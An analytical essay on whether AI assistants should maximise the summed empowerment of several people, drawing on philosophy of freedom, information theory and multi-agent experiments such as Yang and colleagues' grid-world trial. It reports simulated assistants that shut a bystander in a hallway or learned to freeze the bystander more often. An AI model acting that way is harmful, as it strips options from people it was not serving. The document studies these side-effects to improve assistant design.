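Carter replies that freedom has two kinds of value. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, Carter (1995) distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom. The freedom to worship has specific value, which depends on the value of worship. Carter argues that freedom also has non-specific value, which does not depend on what any particular option is worth, so a measure of how much freedom someone has should ignore the value of the options. In the interview, Carter says that both kinds of value matter and that measures weighted by value can be useful, but that they do not measure how much freedom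 someone has. On this view, Londoners could have more valuable freedoms even if Albanians had more freedom.

Garnett collects several reasons for non-specific value. A government may be wrong about which options are valuable, people discover better ways to live by trying things, and acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life. Designers leave people's goals out of empowerment for similar reasons.

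Others deny that freedom has any value of this kind. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues that freedom matters only because it enables people to do valuable things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls thought that calls for maximum or equal liberty really refer to a list of particular liberties chosen for other reasons. If they are right, an AI designer should protect the liberties on such a list instead of maximising a total.

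Garnett defends a measure that counts options but gives extra weight to especially valuable ones. He discusses a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers couples a large choice of fonts for the licence. Going from 64 fonts to 128 would add almost 1 bit for each couple who can already marry. Allowing a same-sex couple to marry with one plain licence would add 1 bit, but hardly anyone would think the two gains equally important.

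The simplest way to include importance in goal-attainment power is to multiply each goal's term by a weight:

Power = log₂ Σ_g w_g · C_g^ζ

Leaving delay aside, suppose worship has a weight of 15 and staying at home has a weight of 1. A person free to do either has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A person forced to worship still has log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits, despite having no choice. This supports Carter's claim that weighting by value measures something other than freedom.

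Such weights also do not settle how much one person's bits should count against another's. Doubling all of Ana's weights adds 1 bit to her power in every future, which changes no decision about a fixed population. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. If all 1,000 states in the first office are equally likely goals, and so are the 10 in the second, this only subtracts 9.97 bits from the first person's figures and 3.32 from the second's. Repairing the first office would still count three times as much as repairing the second.

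The designer has to put the weight λ outside the logarithm to make Ana's gains count for more than Ben's. Counting goals does not determine that weight. Neither does Carter's defence of measuring freedom, because more freedom can be valuable for everyone without an extra bit being equally valuable to each person. Carter thinks people have a right to equal freedom, and does not recommend maximising total freedom. He thinks the strongest form of the equal-freedom principle would make everyone's equal share as large as possible.

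## Adding bits when people affect one another

Even on a common scale, adding two people's bits can count the same thing twice. The sum is a correct total when their options are separate, as Ana's and Ben's have been so far. If each of them has a switch that works their own lamp, each has 1 bit, and together they can produce four arrangements of the two lamps, which is 2 bits. The group's joint capacity is the most information that everyone's combined actions can carry into later states, and here it equals the sum.

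Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv call such cases non-interfering in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. In one of their examples, two agents stand on a line of tiles. Each can step left, step right or stay, but they cannot share a tile. With two empty tiles between them they never collide, so each has three outcomes (1.58 bits) and their joint capacity is 3.17 bits. The joint capacity falls to 3 bits with one empty tile between them, and to 2.58 bits when they are side by side, because only six of the nine arrangements remain. But if we calculate each agent's capacity assuming that the other is about to step out of the way, each still has 1.58 bits, and the sum is still 3.17.

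### A lamp with two switches

Suppose the two housemates from the first section who share a lamp are Ana and Ben. The lamp has a switch at each end of the hall and is lit when exactly one switch is up. Ana uses one switch and Ben uses the other. The number of bits Ana has depends on what the designer assumes about Ben's switch.

If Ana and Ben each know the position of the other's switch, each has 1 bit and the sum is 2, as before. If Ben's switch is equally likely to be up or down and Ana can't tell which, the lamp will be lit half the time whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. If Ben is equally uncertain about Ana's switch, he also has 0 bits, and the sum is 0. But if they agreed on whether the lamp should be lit, they could always get that result together, so their joint capacity is 1 bit.

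The chain rule for mutual information explains the discrepancy. With A for Ana's action, B for Ben's and L for the state of the lamp,

I(A, B; L) = I(A; L) + I(B; L | A)

The information that both switches together give about the lamp is what Ana's switch gives alone, plus what Ben's adds once Ana's is known. When both people flip their switches at random, this is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The sum of 2 counts what each switch adds once the other is known, and the sum of 0 counts what each switch gives alone.

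If people act independently of each other, knowing what Ben did can only make Ana's action more informative. The joint figure therefore always lies between the two sums:

I(A; L) + I(B; L) ≤ I(A, B; L) ≤ I(A; L | B) + I(B; L | A)

All three are equal when each person controls a separate outcome. In an intermediate case, where Ben's switch is up only a tenth of the time, Ana has 0.53 bits, like the passenger in the unreliable lift, and Ben's choices account for the other 0.47.

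The rule extends to any number of people, as long as each person's term treats the actions of everyone counted before them as known. Adding terms this way gives the right total for any given pattern of behaviour, but each person's credit depends on the order of counting. With the lamp, the person counted first gets 0 bits and the person counted second gets 1. Averaging over both orders gives them half a bit each.

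### What an assistant would do about the lamp

The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sum if each knows the other's action | Sum if the other acts at random | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben each control one lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana controls both lamps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both switches work the same lamp | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The same lamp, with Ben's switch disconnected | 1 | 1 | 1 |

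If the designer assumes that other people act at random, an assistant can raise the total from 0 to 1 bit by disconnecting Ben's switch. It could also draw up a rota that lets Ana control the lamp on odd days and Ben on even days, which gives each of them half a bit on average. Capdepuy and colleagues show that a shared signal can let people take turns like this and so divide control in new ways, without raising the total above what the lamp allows. Most people would much prefer the rota, but both options total 1 bit, so an assistant maximising the sum would be indifferent between them.

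This problem goes away if we assume that each person knows what the others do, because disconnecting Ben's switch then lowers the total from 2 bits to 1. But the assumption creates another problem. Suppose an assistant connects a switch in each of a street's 100 homes to a single street lamp, which is lit when an odd number of switches are up. A resident who knows the other 99 positions can decide whether the lamp is lit, so if all of them know this, each has 1 bit and the total is 100. The total would be the same if each home had its own lamp, but with a single lamp the residents together control only 1 bit.

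Goal-attainment power is closer to the version with random behaviour, because Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. If Ben is as likely to want the hall dark as lit, Ana gets the lighting she wants half the time. If we count only these two outcomes and set ζ = 2, her power falls from 1 bit to −1. If the model of behaviour includes a custom that Ben leaves the switch alone in the evenings, her power in the evenings returns to 1 bit. This is sensible because people who share a home rely on such customs, but it makes the total depend on how well the assistant predicts them.

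### Joint capacity as an objective

A designer could avoid double counting by maximising joint capacity directly. Van der Heiden and colleagues define it, under the name of joint empowerment, as

J(s) = max I( everyone's actions ; next state | present state s )

where the maximum is over all the ways in which the group could act together. Joint capacity is at least as large as any one member's own empowerment. It is also cheaper to calculate than the influence of each agent on every other, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size.

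Van der Heiden and colleagues added joint capacity as a bonus to the shared reward of simulated agents learning to cooperate. In one task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. Their success rate rose from 80.5% with a standard training method to 95.9% with the bonus, and their collision rate fell from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulation with three cars, the collision rate at junctions fell from 12.7% to 5.6%. Crowded agents have little room to manoeuvre, so the bonus encourages them to keep apart.

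These agents were a team with one reward, so it didn't matter which of them had the control, but it matters a great deal to people. Disconnecting Ben's switch leaves joint capacity at 1 bit, and giving Ana both lamps leaves it at 2. The sum doesn't change in the two-lamp case either. But unlike joint capacity, it is calculated from a figure for each person, so a reviewer can see that Ben has nothing, and a designer can give his bits more weight.

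It also assumes that people coordinate perfectly. Suppose Ana and Ben can each put a coin in a jar or not, and only the number of coins matters. If they act independently, their actions carry at most 1.5 bits, because one coin is twice as likely as none or two. If they coordinate, they can make all three results equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits. In a numerical search of simple two-agent systems, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. An assistant that assumes coordination could still greatly overestimate the capacity of people who are strangers or disagree.

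In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention a possible compromise, which is to give every group of people a power figure based on what the group can achieve together, and to build the aggregate from all these figures. However, the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of people. Ten people form 1,023 groups, counting each person as a group of one.

### Agents that treat one another as noise

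Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate individual figures for agents that affect one another continuously. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions are noise on that signal. In the formula used earlier for Ana and Ben, this adds a term to the noise:

Bits = ½ log₂( 1 + budget / (noise + interference from others) )

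The interference each agent faces depends on how the others act, and how they should act depends on the interference they face. Shah and colleagues therefore start from a guess and use water-filling to find the best pattern of action for one agent at a time, keeping the others' patterns fixed. They repeat this until no agent's pattern changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing its pattern alone.

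Such an equilibrium need not have the highest total. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a budget of 3 and a noise of 1, so each would have 1 bit if left alone. If their actions disturb each other at full strength, each has 0.40 bits, for a total of 0.81. Neither gains by holding back. But if Ben did nothing, the total would rise to Ana's 1 bit, so an assistant maximising the sum would have a reason to stop one of them from acting. Letting both act gives a higher total only if less than two-thirds of the strength of each person's actions reaches the other.

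Shah and colleagues' first experiment had two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment was its influence over its own angle 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian of vertical. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. Neither got upright with less than about 0.5 units of torque.

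The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum got upright over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not have done so alone. Giving the helper more torque extended this range further.

The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a flat surface. Each agent tended to turn towards its neighbours' heading but could also steer. Its empowerment was its influence over its own heading. Without steering, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a separate run with 100 agents, 99 of them maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment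 rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock. The other agents aligned and lost their freedom of direction.

None of these agents maximised the sum. Because the number of agents in the flock was fixed, a higher average also meant a higher total, so selfish agents had a higher total than agents that merely followed their neighbours. This does not show how close they came to the highest total possible. More importantly, the pendulum results do not show whether maximising the sum would lead to cooperation or domination. When both pendulums were upright, each agent had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent had in an unequal pair. Cooperation gives a higher sum only if the weaker agent gains more from it than the stronger one loses. The helper results do not answer this question either, because the helpers ignored their own empowerment, which the sum would include.

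The method also relies on approximations. It treats actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise run by itself, and each agent chooses its next move as if the others were about to do nothing. But people often anticipate one another and can give one another orders.

### Power over other people

Suppose Ben goes to whichever of eight rooms Ana tells him to. Her instructions give her 3 bits of influence over where he ends up, and the definition of channel capacity gives no reason to exclude them, since Ben is part of her environment. Ben also has 3 bits, because he could ignore her and walk to any room. The sum is 6 bits, although together they determine only which of eight rooms Ben is in.

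Ben's effective empowerment depends on how the designer sets up the model. If the present state includes Ana's instruction, Ben's movements are fully predictable and he has 0 bits. If it doesn't, his movements vary with her instructions and carry 3 bits, so he gets credit for choices that Ana made. The chain rule gives a total of 3 bits for the two of them, because Ben's movements add no information once Ana's instruction is known.

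Van der Heiden and colleagues also measure this kind of influence directly. Their "transfer empowerment" is the most information that one agent's action can carry into another agent's next action. In a task where a speaker guides a listener past obstacles that only the speaker can see, a bonus for this influence reduced the obstacle hit rate from 49% to 31%. Responsiveness is useful in a listener, but the measure is just as high for a servant who never refuses, so a designer who added it to people's scores would reward obedience as well as attention.

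Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, follows the political scientist Mario Stoppino in separating power, which works through a person's will, from violence, which does not. Someone who obeys an order to leave a room at gunpoint has submitted to power, while someone who is pushed out has suffered violence. Carter adopts a strict conception of freedom, in which a person loses the freedom to do something only when it is made impossible, so the person at gunpoint is still free to stay.

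Channel capacity gives the same result over a short horizon, since staying and leaving remain two distinct outcomes, but it shows a loss over a longer one. If the person could normally do any of eight things next, whether they stayed or left, they have 16 possible futures, or 4 bits. If staying means death, they have nine (death, plus the eight that follow leaving), or about 3.2 bits. Carter also argues that several forms of power restrict freedom even on the strict conception. The argument relies partly on distinguishing the freedom to do one particular thing from a person's overall freedom.

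Effective empowerment falls under the threat, because everyone leaves and their behaviour no longer varies. But offers can lower it too. Carter points out that an offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will usually change more drivers' behaviour than a $10 fine for parking there. If every driver accepts the money, their effective empowerment over where they park falls to zero, yet few people would say the offer made them less free.

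How a designer counts commands can determine whether ending slavery raises the total. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* considers abolition in the United States, which freed some 12% of the population, and notes that the country would clearly have become freer if nobody else's freedom had changed. But slaveholders lost the power to command. Suppose a slaveholder could assign each of ten people to any of eight tasks, and after abolition those ten people choose for themselves.

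If only the slaveholder's orders count, the total is 30 bits both before and after abolition. If the designer also counts what the enslaved people could do by disobeying, over a horizon too short to include the punishment, abolition lowers the total from 60 bits to 30. Abolition raises the total, from 0 bits to 30, only if the designer leaves out the slaveholder's bits and recognises that the enslaved people were not choosing.

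Excluding all influence that passes through another person's decisions would make some paralysed people look powerless, because they may act almost entirely through a carer. It would also leave out the way most people get things done, which is by asking or paying others. A carer differs from an enslaved person in having consented and being able to leave, and the designer would have to put these differences into the model separately. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's capability to influence other people's power, and they recommend combining game theory with evidence on how people behave.

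### Whether total liberty can grow

If every gain in one person's control meant an equal loss for others, the total could never change and maximising it would be pointless. The philosopher Hillel Steiner defends a similar claim about liberty. His Law of Conservation of Liberty holds that there can be no absolute gain or loss of individual liberty, according to *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 1996), a critical review of his book. If Ana puts a beer in her refrigerator, she becomes free to fetch it, but Ben becomes unfree to fetch it. On this view the two changes cancel out, so total liberty stays the same however many beers people acquire.

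The argument depends on Steiner's view that two people can't both have the same fully specified freedom at the same time. In his example, the tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe could both be free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but not both free to win. The review replies that each player in a match is free to concede it even if they can't both concede, because neither is in fact stopping the other. This disagreement is much like the one about the hall lamp. On the review's account, each person is free if the other happens to leave the option open, which corresponds to the sum of 2 bits. Steiner counts only freedoms that people could all exercise together.

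Steiner's law does not hold for bits, because channel capacity subtracts nothing for what other people prevent. A second lamp adds a bit to the total whoever controls it. But something like the law holds when the number of things to control is fixed and each has exactly one controller. Ten switches for ten separate lamps give people 10 bits in total, however the switches are divided. In a footnote to *How Free* (1983), Steiner quotes Karl Marx's remark that freedom of the press exists even under censorship, because the government has it. If 1,000 writers each decide whether one article appears, they have 1,000 bits in total, and the total is the same if a censor makes all the decisions instead.

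Carter agrees that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom but denies that the sum is constant. Part of his reply concerns the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that a group can be collectively unfree even though each member is free. In Cohen's best-known example, ten people are in a locked room with one key, and any one of them, but only one, can use it to leave. If each person's empowerment is calculated assuming that the others stay, the sum is 10 bits, the same as if everybody had a key. The joint capacity is only 3.5 bits, because there are 11 possible results.

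Carter thinks that whatever is true in Cohen's claim can be put in terms of individual unfreedom. For example, each person in the room cannot leave once somebody else has. He accepts Cohen's point that a group's freedom can vary with its system of property rights, which contradicts Steiner's law. The hall lamp example supports this point, at least when the bits are calculated as if other people act at random. A rule about who may use the switches on which days raises the total from 0 bits to 1, even though the wiring stays the same.

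## Training an assistant on summed empowerment

As with the lamp with two switches, what one person can do in a hallway that fits one person at a time depends on the other. An assistant that can block the hallway can also decide which of them gets to use it. Yang and colleagues trained simulated assistants in small grid worlds with bottlenecks like this, first to empower one person and then to raise the summed empowerment of two. Their paper, which first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in July 2026, seems to contain the only published trial of summed empowerment as an assistant's objective.

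*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner) starts from caregiving, where a carer may want to improve someone's general autonomy rather than help with one particular task. But carers usually work around other people, and a robot helping a nurse might get in a patient's way.

### What helping one person costs another

Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander are simulated people who walk towards their own goal squares, score a point on arrival and then get a new goal at random. A box in the way stops them. The empowering assistant doesn't know anyone's goal. In some versions it occupies a square and can move only the boxes next to it, while in others it has no body and can move any box. It may also be able to freeze the bystander.

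Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and tested assistants under four conditions that differed in these abilities. They added up the bystander's effective empowerment over each 50-step episode, giving slightly less weight to later steps. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower with the trained assistant than with a baseline assistant that acts at random.

An assistant trained to empower the user disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that knew the user's goal and was trained to help reach it disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96%, so the problem is not limited to training on empowerment. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

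These percentages come from rooms that make conflict likely. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few free neighbouring squares, puts boxes around the user, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. At the start, then, the user has a lot to gain from moving boxes and the bystander has a lot to lose. The percentages would probably be lower in ordinary rooms. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which itself gets in the way, so a bystander could be worse off than with no assistant and still not count as disempowered.

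In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box aside, which helped the user but shut the bystander in the hallway. Stepping out of the way without pushing anything would have helped the user just as much. In another such layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on, although its objective did not mention the bystander.

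Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. They define a trade-off action as one that, compared with what the random assistant would do, raises the user's expected empowerment over the rest of the episode and lowers the bystander's. The bystander ends up disempowered if

η · δ > ε

where η is how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, δ is the least that each one costs the bystander, and ε is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. Three extra trade-off actions that each cost at least 0.2 bits add up to a loss of at least 0.6 bits, which the bystander recovers only if the assistant's other actions give back as much.

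The theorem is nearly trivial, but it helps predict what adding the bystander's bits would change. An assistant that serves only the user will accept a loss to the bystander for any gain to the user, however small, while one that maximises the sum will accept it only if the user gains more than the bystander loses. Summing should therefore prevent careless harm, like the needless push in the hallway, but not harm that raises the total.

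### Adding the bystander's bits

To test the sum, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of one layout in which the assistant could push and pull neighbouring boxes. They kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same and moved the goals and a key. To score, a person had to pick up the key and then enter the goal. This time they counted the bystander as disempowered if, between the first five and the last five rounds of training, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

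The single-user assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not use the box to block it.

The sum did much better than Yang and colleagues had predicted, as they had expected it not to solve the problem. In 52% of the 106 layouts, the assistant trained on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the other 48% it made no significant difference. Across all 106, the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the single-user assistant, and the user's was significantly lower.

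The division into two groups is less reliable than the comparison across all the layouts. An appendix to the first version of the paper counts 51 layouts in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 in which the bystander was still disempowered. These counts give 48% and 52%, the reverse of the percentages in the main text. The researchers also sorted the layouts by result before testing each group, so the significant rise they found in the first group is unsurprising, since its layouts were chosen because the bystander's empowerment had risen.

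The changes were also small. In the better group, the bystander finished with 2.08% more empowerment than with a random assistant, and in the other group with 0.59% less. Summing seems mainly to have prevented the harm that the single-user assistant did, without giving the bystander many new options.

It is less clear why the user gained less empowerment and less reward than with the single-user assistant. The new assistant probably couldn't always spare the bystander without making the user worse off, since two people can't use the same narrow hallway at once. It may also have learned less well from a training signal that combined two noisy estimates. In the original layout, at least, both people still did significantly better with the summed objective than with a random assistant.

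The first version of the paper treats the user's loss as a drawback, because the assistant's job was to help the user. The revision suggests that an assistant that accepts this loss might be better aligned with society's wider interests. Summed empowerment gives the user no extra weight, so the loss counts against the assistant only if it exceeds the bystander's gain.

Summing moved some of the benefit from the user, who started out trapped in a corner with few options, to the bystander, who started with many. Giving the bystander any weight would tend to have this effect, because the comparison is with an assistant that ignored the bystander completely. The shift is therefore probably not specific to summing, though it resembles the concentration that critics of the sum fear.

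Van der Heiden and colleagues used joint capacity, so their good results are not evidence for the summed objective, although Yang and colleagues cite them as showing that the sum improves coordination.

### How the estimate could bias the total

Both assistants learned from an estimate of empowerment, which the researchers calculate as follows.

1. Start from the present state and choose one of the person's possible actions. The simulated person takes it while everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random.
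2. For the remaining two of the three steps, everybody acts at random, including the person.
3. Record the square where the person ends up, and repeat many times to find how likely each square is after that first action.
4. Do the same for every other action, and calculate the mutual information between first action and final square, with all actions equally likely.

For the summed objective, the assistant receives this figure for the user plus the same figure for the bystander.

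The procedure takes little computation, but it leaves out much of what a person can do. Although the paper defines the signal as the person's whole sequence of actions, the estimate uses only the first action, and the random steps that follow hide most of its effect. Suppose people can step in four directions or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves them where they are. The figures below are for three steps with nobody else nearby.

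| Where the person is | Squares within reach | Bits if they plan all three steps | Bits by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped on one square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In a long corridor | 7 | 2.81 | 0.30 |
| On a large open floor | 25 | 4.64 | 0.71 |

The figures in the last column are too low by a larger factor for the corridor than for the open floor. This can change the assistant's choices, whereas an equal factor would not. Suppose an assistant can either let a trapped person into a corridor or let someone else out of a corridor onto an open floor. With planned steps, freeing the trapped person adds 2.81 bits and the alternative adds 1.84. By the estimate, freeing the trapped person adds 0.30 and the alternative adds 0.42, so the assistant would help the person who is already freer. An experiment that used this estimate could therefore find concentration that the definition of empowerment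 does not imply.

The short horizon favours people in the middle of a room. A person at the centre of an empty five-by-five grid can reach 21 squares in three steps, which is 4.4 bits if they plan their route. A person in a corner can reach only 10, or 3.3 bits, although either could get anywhere with a few more steps. The training partly corrects for this by scoring the assistant at every step of the episode, so a distant obstacle begins to count once somebody walks up to it, but not if they see it from far away and turn back.

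Recording only the final square leaves out everything people do besides moving. In the 110 layouts, nobody can score without the key, but the key adds nothing to the estimate unless it changes where a person can walk. This may not have mattered much when both people had similar tasks. In a sum over a delivery driver and a programmer, the estimate would count most of the driver's work but almost none of the programmer's.

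Finally, the estimate assumes that the assistant acts randomly, even though the assistant is the one being trained. The estimate therefore reflects how the boxes and people are arranged, but not what the assistant will do next. If the assistant is standing in a hallway and has learned never to leave, the estimate still includes the chance that it will wander off. If the assistant has learned to clear the way whenever somebody approaches, the estimates for the people who benefit don't rise until it has moved the box. The sum will tend to undervalue an assistant that responds reliably to requests, especially for the people who depend on it most.

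Random behaviour also makes the other person a weak competitor. If one free square lies between the user and the bystander, then in the simulation each can usually step into it, because the other usually does something else. The total therefore includes nearly the full value of that square twice.

### What two people in a grid leave untested

The trial had two people with equal weights and no planned difference in ability. One began in a worse position, but both moved in the same way and could have made equal use of the same help. The trial therefore can't show whether the sum favours people who are better at using help. The population was also fixed, so the assistant couldn't raise the total by changing who was counted.

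The simulated people also did not adapt to the assistant. In the first version of the paper, they learned to reach their goals alongside an assistant that acted at random, and the researchers then froze their behaviour before training the real one. A human bystander who kept finding the hallway blocked would take another route, complain, or move the box back.

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a grid world in 2025, but with only one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot had no information about which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The researchers set the inequality aversion at ξ = 1, but with a single person there was no inequality between people. Any increase in that person's power raises both a plain sum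 and an inequality-averse aggregate, so the result does not favor either one. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave further experiments to a companion paper.

Shah and colleagues experimented with much larger groups, in flocks, and with linked pendulums that varied in strength, a kind of planned difference that Yang and colleagues' trial lacks. However, all of these agents pursued objectives other than summed empowerment.

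### A test of concentration

A better experiment would limit how much help the assistant can give and vary how well people can use it. Suppose Ana and Ben are in separate rooms, so neither can obstruct the other. Each has one open door, and the assistant can open eight more in total. Ana always reaches the door she chooses. Half the time, Ben reaches the door he chooses, and otherwise he ends up at one of his open doors at random. The channel capacities are then as follows.

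| Extra doors for Ana | Extra doors for Ben | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.32 | 0.55 | 2.87 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The total is highest when Ana gets seven of the eight doors. If Ben were as reliable as Ana, the total would be highest with four each, so a second version with two reliable people would serve as a control. An assistant using Heitzig and Potham's aggregate with ξ = 1 would choose four each even when Ben is unreliable. These predictions differ enough that a fairly small experiment could distinguish them.

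There are only nine ways to divide the doors, so the researchers could calculate the best one exactly and compare it with what the assistant learns. If the assistant learned to give Ana seven doors, the concentration would come from the objective. If it learned a different division, they could retrain it with exact capacities instead of the estimate to find out whether the estimate or the learning caused the difference. They should also swap the two rooms, in case one is easier for the assistant to reach. Before the experiment, they should decide what result would count as concentration.

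The assistant should be able to offer more than one kind of help, because maximizing the sum may lead it to help Ben when it can improve his reliability, even if it would neglect him when it could only open doors. Suppose it can make Ben as reliable as Ana but must then open fewer doors. If it must give up three doors, it can still open five, and the best total is 3.58 bits, with three open doors for one person and four for the other. That is more than 3.19, so the assistant should help Ben. If it must give up four doors, the best total is 3.17 bits, so the assistant should leave Ben as he is and open seven doors for Ana. If the assistant switched abruptly between these two cases, that would be strong evidence that it was following the sum.

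The researchers could then add more people. With five people like Ana, five like Ben and 40 extra doors, maximizing the sum still means giving seven doors to each Ana and one to each Ben. After that, the researchers could connect the rooms with shared hallways and see how much of the pattern remains when people interfere with one another.

Training these assistants takes little computing. Yang and colleagues report that training one assistant in one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, it would take about 12 hours to do 240 runs, which would cover every combination of three objectives, two ways of measuring empowerment and two room arrangements, with 20 repetitions of each.

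Empowerment is harder to estimate in richer worlds, but the methods are improving. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent could carry out from its present state, and trains the agent to reach states that are good starting points for many skills. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent trained this way learned to build a house. That agent was increasing its own empowerment, whereas an experiment on summed empowerment would have to estimate skills for several other people. Shah and colleagues found that agents far apart in a flock had almost no effect on one another, so researchers could save a great deal of calculation by ignoring those effects.

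Experiments with real people would be a bigger step. Yang and colleagues warn that a summed objective requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. For example, a visitor who has just walked into a hospital ward can do things that the ward's assistant has no record of, and any option missing from the assistant's model adds nothing to the total empowerment it calculates.

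## Keeping, amending or replacing the sum

Options missing from the assistant's model would distort any measure of a group's power, so they are no reason to prefer a different objective. The best-developed alternative to the sum is the inequality-averse aggregate that Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive from nine conditions on how an assistant should combine people's power. The sum of bits meets six of these conditions.

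### The nine conditions

| Condition | What it requires | Does the sum of bits meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Only people's individual power figures matter | Yes |
| Anonymity | Swapping two people's figures changes nothing | Yes |
| Monotonicity | A gain to anyone raises the score, and tiny changes have tiny effects | Yes |
| Independence | People with the same figure in two futures do not affect the ranking of those futures | Yes |
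| Disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | No, the total becomes infinite |
| Delay invariance | Delaying everyone's goals equally leaves the ranking as it was | Yes, for a fixed population |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power to a less powerful person, without reversing who has more, raises the score | No, the total stays the same |
| Limited trade-off | For some losses, no gain to one equally powerful person can make up | No, an equal gain always makes up |
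| Additivity for one person | One person's score adds up across independent parts of life | Yes |

The three failures all happen because a bit adds the same amount to the total no matter who has it. Moving a bit from someone with 10 to someone with 2 leaves their total at 12. If two people have 5 bits each and one loses everything, the total is restored once the other has 10.

Delay invariance is less obvious. With a discount of 0.9 per step and ζ = 2, delaying every goal by one step lowers each person's empowerment by 0.3 bits. In a fixed group, every total falls by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the options being compared have different numbers of people. Before the delay, three people with 1 bit each total 3 bits and rank above one person with 2.5 bits. After it, the three total 2.1 bits and rank below that person, who has 2.2.

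Heitzig and Potham argued for a similar requirement in 2025 on the grounds that an assistant should not change its behaviour if a modeller discovers a new uncertainty that makes every goal less likely by the same factor. This seems reasonable, but the 2026 condition has a technical flaw. It applies only when every capability falls by the same factor, and in the 2026 version each person always has a goal that the present state already satisfies. That goal's capability is 1 however long the other goals take, so taken literally the condition never applies. The derivation works if one leaves that goal out, as the 2025 version did.

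### How the conditions lead to the aggregate

Individualism, anonymity, monotonicity and independence together require the assistant to rank futures by a sum, Σ f(Iᵢ), where Iᵢ is person *i*'s power in bits and *f* is an increasing function. This follows from a theorem the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959. The four conditions place almost no other limits on *f*.

Delay invariance removes most of the candidates. Suppose a designer multiplies people's bits, which is the same as taking *f* to be a logarithm. Two people with 8 and 2 bits then score 16 and beat two people with 5 and 3 bits, who score 15. A delay that takes 1 bit from everyone changes the scores to 7 and 8 and reverses the ranking. Apart from changes of scale and starting point, only three kinds of function avoid such reversals:

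- f(I) = 2^(ξI), which adds up options, or a power of them
- f(I) = I, which adds up bits
- f(I) = −2^(−ξI), which gives the aggregate

Heitzig and Potham choose among the candidate functions by requiring either inequality aversion or limited trade-off. Either requirement selects the last function, the only one that gives extra bits less weight as a person gains more and the only one with a ceiling. Because they also want additivity for one person, they then take a logarithm of the whole sum, which puts the result in bits.

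The condition about an all-powerful person would have been enough on its own to settle the choice. If adding somebody with unlimited power must change nothing, that person's term has to approach zero, whereas the terms for options and bits grow without limit. A designer who accepts that condition along with delay invariance and the first four is therefore committed to inequality aversion. The condition also causes the aggregate's strange treatment of births and deaths, even though it sounds harmless.

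### What the sum has in its favour

The sum and the aggregate are both impartial, and both rise whenever anyone gains. Neither rewards levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. These virtues are therefore no reason to prefer the sum to the aggregate, though some egalitarian objectives lack the second one. Suppose a designer subtracts twice the gap between two people from their total. If Ana has 10 bits and Ben has 2, they score 12 − 16 = −4, and the assistant could raise the score to 4 by cutting Ana down to 2.

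The sum's real advantage is that its overall value equals the total of its values for independent parts of life, however many people there are, whereas this holds for the aggregate only with one person. Suppose Ana has 2 bits at work and none at home, while Ben has none at work and 2 at home. The sum is 2 for work, 2 for home and 4 overall. With ξ = 1, the aggregate is −0.32 for work and −0.32 for home, but 1 overall, because each person's 2 bits in one part of life make up for having none in the other.

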